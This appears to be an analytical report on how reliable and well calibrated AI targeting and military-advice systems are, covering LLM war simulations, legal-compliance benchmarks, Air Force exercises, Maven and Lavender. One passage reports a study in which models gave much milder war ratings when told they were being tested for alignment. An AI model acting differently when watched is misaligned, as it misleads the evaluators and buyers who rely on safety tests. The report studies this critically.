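Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, because half the options were strikes. The simulation had no human players, so nobody knows how often officers given the same list would have chosen a civilian target. The models also lacked what a military system would have, such as a no-strike list, real target data and rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. A developer could remove hospitals from the options. Real data could also add errors that the simulation left out, such as outdated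 records.

Drinkall argues that the risks could persist in models retrained for military use, because it is hard to remove behaviors a model has already learned. The experiment didn't test this. Its results support the claim that models differ under identical conditions better than they predict how often any of them would recommend an unlawful strike in a war.

### Newer models and written plans

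*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. GPT-4o tied for the best score, 95.4 percent, yet it had attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The questions quote or paraphrase a rule and offer three answers, so they test whether a model can recognise the rule, which is easier than applying it unprompted during a war.

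*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a task closer to staff work. Each model wrote a course of action for each of 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Three AI models then graded the plans using checklists of legal constraints that military lawyers had prepared.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 percent of the cases where a constraint applied, compared with 88.5 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 85 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31 to 38.5 percent, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. When Li and colleagues cut one small model's numerical precision to a quarter of normal, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. A force that needs software to work offline may have to use models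 this small.

Most violations occurred because the model failed to notice a constraint. Models that named more of the relevant constraints broke fewer of them. Switching on a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before it answers, raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This would be easy to do and could plausibly help, but they tested only the built-in reasoning modes.

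The researchers also removed or altered parts of each scenario to imitate the confusion of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality on the full scenarios, 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. When conflicting reports replaced 40 percent of the facts, it scored 0.48. Any adviser does worse with less information, and the study has no human scores for comparison, so it is unclear how large a drop is reasonable. The models' behaviour is more informative than the scores, because the models tended to pick one of two conflicting reports and ignore the other, or to compare troop numbers and ignore everything else, instead of asking for clarification or advising caution.

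Li and colleagues call such plans "confidently flawed", but they graded only the plans and did not record any stated confidence. One weakness of the grading is that all three AI judges were also among the nine models tested. The judges agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time on the 27 scenarios that both graded, so differences of a few points between the leading models may reflect the judges' errors. The gap between large and small models is much too wide for those errors to explain.

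### How the test itself changes the answer

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of alignment with human values.

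That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's rating fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.8 to nearly zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. Adding it made civilian victims the largest influence for 12, mostly because the models gave less weight to success rather than more weight to civilians. Chupilkin asked the models about starting a war rather than choosing targets, and few tests are so openly labelled as tests. Still, a buyer who runs an obvious safety test could get a better result than the model would give in use.

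Time pressure can change which model performs best. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude won all its games without a deadline but a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. There were few games of each type, so these win rates are uncertain, but the reversal is a reason not to rank models on one kind of scenario and then use them in another.

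### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. The stated probability averaged 88 percent, while 79 percent of the answers were right. This average gap combines large overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones.

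To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers gave the models an American's sex and current age and had them guess the person's age at death. The models then stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the actual probabilities from US life tables. For guesses within 1 year, the models stated a probability of 34 percent on average, but the actual probability was under 10 percent. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, and the actual probability was 92 percent. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed answers that showed signs of this.

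Stated confidence fell as the questions got harder, but not by enough. Subtracting 9 points from every score would make the easy answers even more underconfident and leave most of the error on the hard ones. In targeting, the hard cases are those with poor images or conflicting reports, where a user most needs the score to fall.

The models differed widely in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. On 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 86 percent. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, was right 97 percent of the time with a stated confidence of 82 percent. In the life-expectancy test, the five models sold as reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the true probability much more closely than the other six did. But reasoning did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4, one of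 the five, was right on 45 percent of the puzzles with a stated confidence of 71 percent.

Another test resembles asking a model to check its own earlier report. The researchers showed each model a question and an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Only 52 percent of the answers were right. Average confidence was 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54 percent for o3.

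These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also excluded 54 replies with hedges such as "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them. Some of those replies may have reflected the models' uncertainty better than any that were scored.

### Too many answers at maximum confidence

A confidence score is most useful if a user can act on the high-scoring answers and check the rest. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, tested how well this works with five general language models. Most of the 10,238 questions were about documents such as invoices, security logs and customer messages. Each model had to give a probability for every possible answer. Depending on the model, 23 to 67 percent of answers had the same maximum confidence score.

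Suppose that 1,000 answers all have a confidence of 1.0 and 940 of them are right. A user who needs 95 percent accuracy can't get it by raising the confidence threshold, because the 60 wrong answers have the same confidence as the right ones. For all five models, fewer than 95 percent of the answers at maximal confidence were right, so a user who needed that accuracy could not have accepted any answers unchecked. A user who needed 90 percent accuracy could have accepted 74 percent of the answers from one model and 71 percent from another, but none from the other three.

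Jothi is promoting a rival model, also called Beveridge, which chooses among fixed options without writing text. According to the same tests, its smaller version could handle 76 percent of the questions at 95 percent accuracy. The comparison favours Beveridge in several ways. Jothi generated some of the tests, used one prompt format for the general models and ran them with reasoning switched off or set low, although Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to state their confidence more accurately. The five models did not include the leading closed ones. Beveridge also had trouble with unfamiliar material. Its larger version gave nearly all its answers about customer-support requests a confidence of at least 0.8, and 88 percent of those answers were right.

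### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

Asking for a number is the simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model, and it works with any model and any question. But the numbers are coarse. In the life-expectancy test, more than 90 percent of the non-reasoning models' scores were multiples of five, so a threshold of 0.92 would have the same effect as one of 0.95 on almost all of their answers.

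A developer can instead read the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to a question is a letter, and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.60 and "C" 0.20, with the rest spread over tokens that are not valid answers, then:

confidence in B = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

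For the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two methods, token probabilities were usually higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated. The researchers point out that the comparison is flawed because their models reasoned before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to come next, whether or not C is right. Token probabilities can work better when the model is trained for the task and answers immediately. Beveridge's larger version uses token probabilities this way, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 1 and 4 percentage points on five of six tests.

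Token probabilities are less useful for a written plan. A model can word one claim in many ways, so a low probability may mean only that several wordings were suitable. Some companies also withhold the probabilities from users.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put each of 9,514 prompts on nuclear policy to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time. On prompts about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and at least four agreed 67 percent. An officer who asks only once could receive a fluent justification for a conventional threat without seeing that the model, if asked again, might justify an attack just as fluently.

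The nuclear questions have no right answers, so they can't show whether agreement is a sign of accuracy. On factual questions, the double check by Kalai and colleagues removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, which suggests that agreement is some evidence of accuracy there. The model made the remaining errors twice. Repetition also can't catch an error that comes from the input, because five runs on the same outdated target file may all agree.

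The results of all three methods, like a detector's scores, need to be checked against known outcomes, which are scarce for target advice. Payne's crisis games suggest one way to get such outcomes in a laboratory. Each model had to forecast its opponent's next move and state its confidence before the move was revealed. Researchers could similarly ask a model which of several disguised historical sites was a military target, then check its answers and confidence against the historical record.

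### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also at issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic held that frontier models, the most capable ones available, are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Klare reports that the Pentagon then barred the company.

The calibration studies support Anthropic's claim for general models used as sold. A decision-support system can pass a doubtful case to an analyst, but a fully autonomous weapon can only attack or hold fire, so it depends on a confidence score that drops when the model is likely to be wrong. The general models in Jothi's tests did not provide one, and those in Michael and colleagues' study were most overconfident on the hardest questions. Li and colleagues' finding that even a leading model of early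 2026 planned much worse when reports conflicted also supports the claim. These results are weaker evidence about a model that a military has trained on its own data and tested for one narrow task.

The experiments provide less evidence about software that only advises, because none of them included a human reviewer. Whether a reviewer would catch the model's errors depends on how much time and information that person has. The experiments also can't show whether a company or a government should decide what a model may be used for.

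*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues for wider use of agents built on language models, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. It argues that they probably suit data fusion and battlefield management better than older systems do. This could be true even if the agents have many faults. To test the claim, researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same military data and count the errors of each. None of the experiments on military advice made this comparison.

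## Tests run by armed forces

Armed forces can test targeting software with their own images, trained analysts and real weapons data, which outside researchers seldom have. They publish few results, usually in an officer's remarks or a press release rather than a technical report. Most public results come from the United States.

### The 2021 Air Force test

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the 2021 test that December. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first at finding a single surface-to-surface missile seen from an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence was 90 percent.

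Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Armed forces often have many images from one viewpoint and few from any other, and they can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Developers therefore increasingly train models on artificial images.

His explanation accounts for the low accuracy better than for the high confidence. A program trained on images of missiles from only one angle can't be expected to recognise them from another, but ordinary training does nothing to make it less confident when the angle changes. Training it on overhead images would probably have fixed this failure, but another unfamiliar angle or sensor could have caused a new one.

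The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change made the program less accurate. Simpson didn't give a sample size or explain how the program computed its confidence. He also didn't say whether "accurate" meant the share of missiles it found or the share of its labels that were correct.

Although the sample size is missing, chance is an unlikely explanation for the program's overconfidence, even if the test was tiny. If a calibrated program gave four independent answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, it would get one or none right only about 4 times in 1,000. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is much less certain. If 5 of 20 answers were right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 11 and 47 percent, and several images of the same missile would provide less evidence than the same number of separate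 trials.

A bigger doubt is what the 90 percent measures. If it was the average confidence of all the program's answers, the program was overconfident by 65 percentage points. If it was a typical score for the boxes that passed a threshold, comparing it with the 25 percent accuracy is valid only if both figures cover the same boxes. The test is good evidence that a military program can be badly overconfident after a change of sensor, but it involved only one experimental program, so it can't show how common the problem is.

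### Maven's 60 percent

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the same year, gives Bloomberg's figures for object recognition tests, in which Maven had a success rate of about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for analysts who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times, which credits the same Bloomberg report.

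All three figures measure how well the software or a person recognised objects in images. They don't measure whether a strike hit the right place or whether the object was a lawful target. They also don't show which kind of error was common. A figure of 60% could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 vehicles and missed 40, or that 60 of every 100 labels were right and 40 were false alarms. These errors create different problems for the analyst and for people living nearby.

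An overall rate of 60 percent also depends on the mix of images. If a third of them showed bad conditions and Maven got 30 percent of those right, it must have got 75 percent of the rest right. The same software would have scored higher on a test with more clear desert scenes, especially as its training data consisted largely of desert images.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because neither account gives the time analysts had for each image. Software that recognises fewer objects per image may still find more in an hour because it can search far more images. This is a reason to use it for a first search, if somebody has time to check the results.

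These figures are more than two years old, so developers have had time to retrain the detectors, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published newer results. Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg report, has since written a book on Maven. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, quotes figures that appear to be even older. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Laboratory experiments on distribution shift would lead one to expect such drops.

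Some 2026 coverage of the war with Iran repeats the old figures. Air Force Times quotes them in the present tense in an article about the strike on the school in Minab, and a reader could easily conclude that four in ten American strikes went wrong. The figures are test results published in 2024, so they can't measure the accuracy of strikes made in 2026. They also describe the software's output before an analyst has accepted or rejected it.

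### The DASH exercises

DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, is a series of two-week US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Teams of programmers, mostly from companies, build AI tools that propose battle plans, and the Air Force compares them with plans that military staff make unaided. The Air Force says the tools in the first round, in April 2025, sped up planning sevenfold and made no more mistakes than people. It gave more detail about the next two rounds.

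| Round | AI tools: time | AI tools: valid plans | People: time | People: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | ten plans in about 8 seconds | "on par" with people; 70% in one case | three plans in about 16 minutes | no figure |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | under a minute | 97% (best tool) | about 19 minutes | 48% |

The task in DASH-2 was to choose aircraft and weapons for targets that the exercise had already identified. Some of the AI tools' plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a tool might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy. The tool has left out the weather but has not invented a weapon or a target, so this is not really a hallucination. But such a plan may look sound to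 a reviewer who doesn't think of the weather either. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable and rates the software's accuracy as equal to that of people. Both accounts can be true if many of the human plans were also faulty. The official account also says that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. This estimate was made after the developers had seen what went wrong, so it may not hold for new problems.

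Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, an officer would face about 90 invalid solutions per problem, or 30 if 90 percent were valid. Checking all 300 at a minute each would take five hours. In practice the officer would read only the solutions at the top of the list, so the most important question is whether the tool ranks valid solutions above invalid ones. The Air Force has released no figures on how well the tools do this.

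DASH-3 produced the most favourable result for AI. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, Henley reports that 97 percent of the plans from the best of several AI tools were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the plans made by humans. He also reports that the organisers saw no hallucinations. No results for the other tools are public.

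The people also worked at a disadvantage, as Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the exercise, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic signals. They had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. But the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could read them. The result suggests that a well-prepared tool can beat hurried people at an unfamiliar task. Ohlund considered none of the company tools ready for use.

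DASH-3 also does not show that developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. A tool could therefore score 97 percent without showing that it would rule out an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, in which operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can check the software. DASH-3 tested nearly the opposite. It gave staff unfamiliar problems, so those who most needed the tool's help were also badly placed to notice its mistakes.

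The official article doesn't define "viable" or "tactically valid". It doesn't give the number of plans, identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. Nobody flew the missions, so the plans were supported only by the judges' approval, which is weaker evidence than an outcome. The exercise also supplied the targets, so it didn't test whether they had been identified correctly. In a real war, a detector could mistake a fuel truck for a launcher, and the plan to destroy it could still count as valid.

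In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an exercise called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third built the full plan. Because linked tools can pass errors to each other, it would be especially useful to know what share of the final plans were valid. When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared, Ohlund's team was still analysing the data and had reported only that decisions had become much faster.

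The operators in MASH both used the tools and judged them. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes developers who sat directly behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. The organisers saw the plans improve in the second week. This arrangement is sensible for developing software, but it is a weak test of the tools because the developers adjusted them to the people who then assessed them, and those people had also had a week of practice.

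Another DASH followed in July 2026, but *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) gives no accuracy figures for it. Ohlund wants future rounds to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like those in war, but they will make it harder to judge whether an answer is valid.

### What US rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on testing such weapons. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Developers must test both kinds under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and that failures will be unlikely and limited. "Confidence" here means officials' trust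 in the weapon, not a model's stated confidence.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that an earlier version required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and considers the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, because no test of practical size can rule out rare errors.

After a weapon enters service, the armed services must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. A switch to a different sensor and viewing angle, as in the 2021 test, should trigger one. The directive also assigns particular offices to set minimum levels of reliability and write guidance on testing AI. Operators must receive clear feedback on a weapon's status, but this requirement does not expressly cover how often its high-confidence answers are wrong.

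The directive has a larger gap for software that only recommends targets. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a decision-support system such as Maven appears to fall outside it, even if the software finds the target and proposes the weapon. Software that sends a fire order straight to an artillery unit has arguably become part of a weapon. The boundaries are also disputed more generally, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for testing every AI capability throughout its life, but they are much less specific than the directive.

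### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

The office that oversees realistic testing of major US weapons has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in tests or in combat, and made it independent of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, the office went from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. (Other counts of the original posts differ: an official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians.)

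The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

Hegseth predicted that his order would save more than $300 million a year, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The warning about faulty weapons is a forecast by staff whose own office was cut. They have an interest in the outcome, but they also know the work best. The figures don't show how many of the dropped programmes use AI.

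An August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites GAO's December 2025 finding that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early. Early involvement matters for AI because testers can ask for images from a missing angle before training is finished, when they are easier to add. According to the letter, the Pentagon had by then acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

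Another complaint in the letter is that the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026. Those reports were one of the few places where outsiders could read an independent assessment of whether a weapon worked.

### Calibration results

The 2021 test appears to be the only one by an armed force with a public comparison of stated confidence and accuracy, and that comparison consists of two round numbers in a general's remarks. The Maven figures include no confidence scores, so they can't be used to tell whether the detector was overconfident. The published DASH results don't mention confidence scores either.

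Armed forces may well have measured calibration in secret, and they have a good reason not to publish everything: an enemy who learns that a detector fails in bad weather could wait for bad weather to move its launchers. They would reveal less by publishing only the overall error rate for answers above the working threshold, along with the number of answers it is based on. The Pentagon could also give Congress a classified breakdown by weather, terrain and sensor, so that someone outside the programme could check whether operators should trust a score of 0.9.

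## Error figures from systems in use

Armed forces publish even less about errors in war than about errors in tests. The two best-documented sets of figures come from journalists, and neither compares a system's stated confidence with its accuracy. The first is a reported error rate for Lavender, the Israeli software that scores how likely people are to be militants. The second is a count of civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven was deployed there.

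### How Lavender scores people

The error rate comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

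Lavender learned which features known militants shared, then searched for those features in everyone else. The magazine takes its examples of features from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a similar "target machine" but doesn't name Lavender. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, lists much the same features and adds being named in Hamas files.

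Some of these features become common among civilians in wartime. One of the magazine's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and most people in Gaza soon had to leave their homes. Frequent moves may have set militants apart in peacetime, but a few weeks into the war much of the population was moving often. If the developers did not retrain the software, this distribution shift would have raised the scores of many civilians.

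Human Rights Watch (2024) infers from a 2023 lecture by a Unit 8200 officer that Lavender, or a tool with the same underlying technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. The model is trained on some people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group of civilians and unidentified militants, and it picks out unlabelled people who resemble the labelled ones. Human Rights Watch objects that this involves a lot of guesswork. The method can work if the labelled people are typical of all militants. In this case they were probably more senior than the people Lavender had to find, since a senior officer told the magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

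Nobody has published the share of people at each Lavender score who were militants, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores were overconfident. The only public accuracy figure is for people the software had selected as targets.

### The 90 percent check

According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand about two weeks into the war and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the software's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

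The sample came from people the software had flagged, so the 10 percent is the share of flags that were wrong, which means a precision of 90 percent. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names. If a tenth of those were wrong, it included 3,700 people who were not militants.

That number is a projection from the sample, and sampling error alone makes it uncertain. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true share of wrong flags could plausibly be from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000. The projection also assumes that the full list was as accurate as the sample.

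The same 3,700 errors are a much smaller share of everyone the software examined. They amount to about 0.16 percent of Gaza's civilians, so an official could truthfully report a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent for the list.

It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. One officer said it "took out thousands", while another said mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two of the war. A third source said the army added everyone on the list to its home-tracking software only some weeks later.

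### Moving the threshold or the definition

A senior officer told the magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, who are more likely to be civilians if the scores have any predictive value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff checked a list of 20,000 people and found that 10 percent were wrongly included. A lower threshold then adds 17,000 people, of whom 30 percent are wrongly included. The longer list contains 7,100 errors, or 19 percent, but officers who remember the check may still believe the list is 90 percent accurate.

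*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a high threshold could reduce the risk to civilians and that a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. The choice of threshold may therefore matter as much as the quality of the model.

Widening the definition of a militant also lengthens the list, but it can lower the reported error rate. The senior officer said a broader definition at times included police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included some civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. A model trained on such labels will flag people with similar communication patterns, and a checker who uses the same definition will count those flags as correct.

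Suppose that 30 of 300 people in a sample have no link to Hamas and another 30 are police officers. The error rate is 10 percent if police count as militants and 20 percent if they don't. The higher rate would mean 7,400 wrong names on a list of 37,000. The magazine's description of the check allows either reading, because it refers in one place to affiliation with Hamas and in another to membership of its military wing. Those are very different groups, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government.

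A correct name can still lead to a strike on the wrong person. The senior officer said that most of the mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home. Checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas might not find this error.

The 10 percent also doesn't measure the share of civilians among the dead. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If 100 strikes each killed the flagged man and three civilian relatives, and 10 of the flagged men were civilians, the strikes would kill 310 civilians. A perfect list would spare 40 of them, the 10 men and their 30 relatives, but the other 270 would still die.

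### The Israeli denial and later reporting

The Israeli military rejects the account in a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). It denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says that the people in it are not confirmed targets. It also says that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently.

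The denial that any prediction takes place is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 officer described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he added that people make the final decision. Three sources also told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people on their likelihood of being militants.

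The magazine reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each target, while the Post's sources said that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Soldiers sometimes attacked without any confirmation, and at times the only check was that the target was male.

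Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the military describes how the process is supposed to work, while the magazine's sources describe what happened. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that anonymous testimony deserves much more caution, because outsiders can't judge what the sources knew or whether they were biased. He also pointed out that not every target file needs a lawyer's review.

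Cox's caution applies most to the 90 percent figure, which seems to rest only on the magazine's sources. There is better evidence that the scores exist. Two separate investigations also reported hurried checks, but their reports can't show how common such checks were. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

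### Somalia before and after Maven

For Maven, the best public figures concern the outcomes of strikes rather than the accuracy of a list. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, examines the period around December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's image recognition at an airbase in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

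| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 (25/64) before to 0.52 (79/153) after, an increase of about a third. Total deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths and the higher rate for about 19.

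The higher rate could be due to chance. About 9 of the earlier strikes (1 in 7) and about 31 of the later ones (1 in 5) harmed civilians. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in four.

The death counts depend on who counts and how. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, had acknowledged only two civilian casualties there by early 2020, according to The Intercept (2020). The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes. The official count was almost certainly too low, but Amnesty's figure can't be used as an average because its researchers could examine only a small part of the country.

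Airwars' own totals also vary with the counting rule. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, fewer than the 104 in the four years of the comparison, probably because the lower figure covers only declared or likely US actions, while the comparison covers alleged strikes. Reporters and monitors may also have paid more attention to Somalia after 2017, which would have led them to find more deaths even if strikes had become no more dangerous.

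### The looser strike rules of 2017

The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the technology. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces could strike only if they were nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed these conditions and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Even without new software, both changes could increase the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

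Later figures also suggest that policy affects the number of US strikes more than technology does. *At Least 12 Somali Civilians* reports 63 US strikes in Somalia in 2019 and 51 during the four years of the Biden administration. The US military still had Maven in those years, so having the software does not by itself lead to more strikes.

Maven could still have contributed to the increase in 2018 and 2019. Shabibi notes that the programme's aims included finding more targets and speeding up strikes. According to Katrina Manson's book on Maven, its early models recognised less than 30 percent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. But the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have done better there than elsewhere.

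To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes secret. If Maven helped with only 15 of the 153 strikes and doubled the civilian deaths in each, it would have added about 6 deaths, too few to show up in the totals. If it had halved the deaths in those strikes, that effect would also have been too small to see in the totals.

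In some cases the military may not know whether AI was used in a strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) covers a strike in Iraq in February 2024. A US Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted.

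### Does AI targeting reduce civilian harm?

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Israeli military told the Post that its own software tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Neither statement included figures that would allow a comparison with strikes planned without AI.

The best argument for the claim is that the software can search far more intelligence than analysts could read. RUSI's commentary suggests that planners could also use it to compare how different weapons and times of attack would affect civilians. A former Israeli officer told the Post that image recognition cut a search for buried rockets from a week to 30 minutes. If analysts spent the saved time checking each target, they could catch more mistakes. Another argument is that emotion can affect soldiers' judgment. The senior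 officer who described the 20-second checks said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

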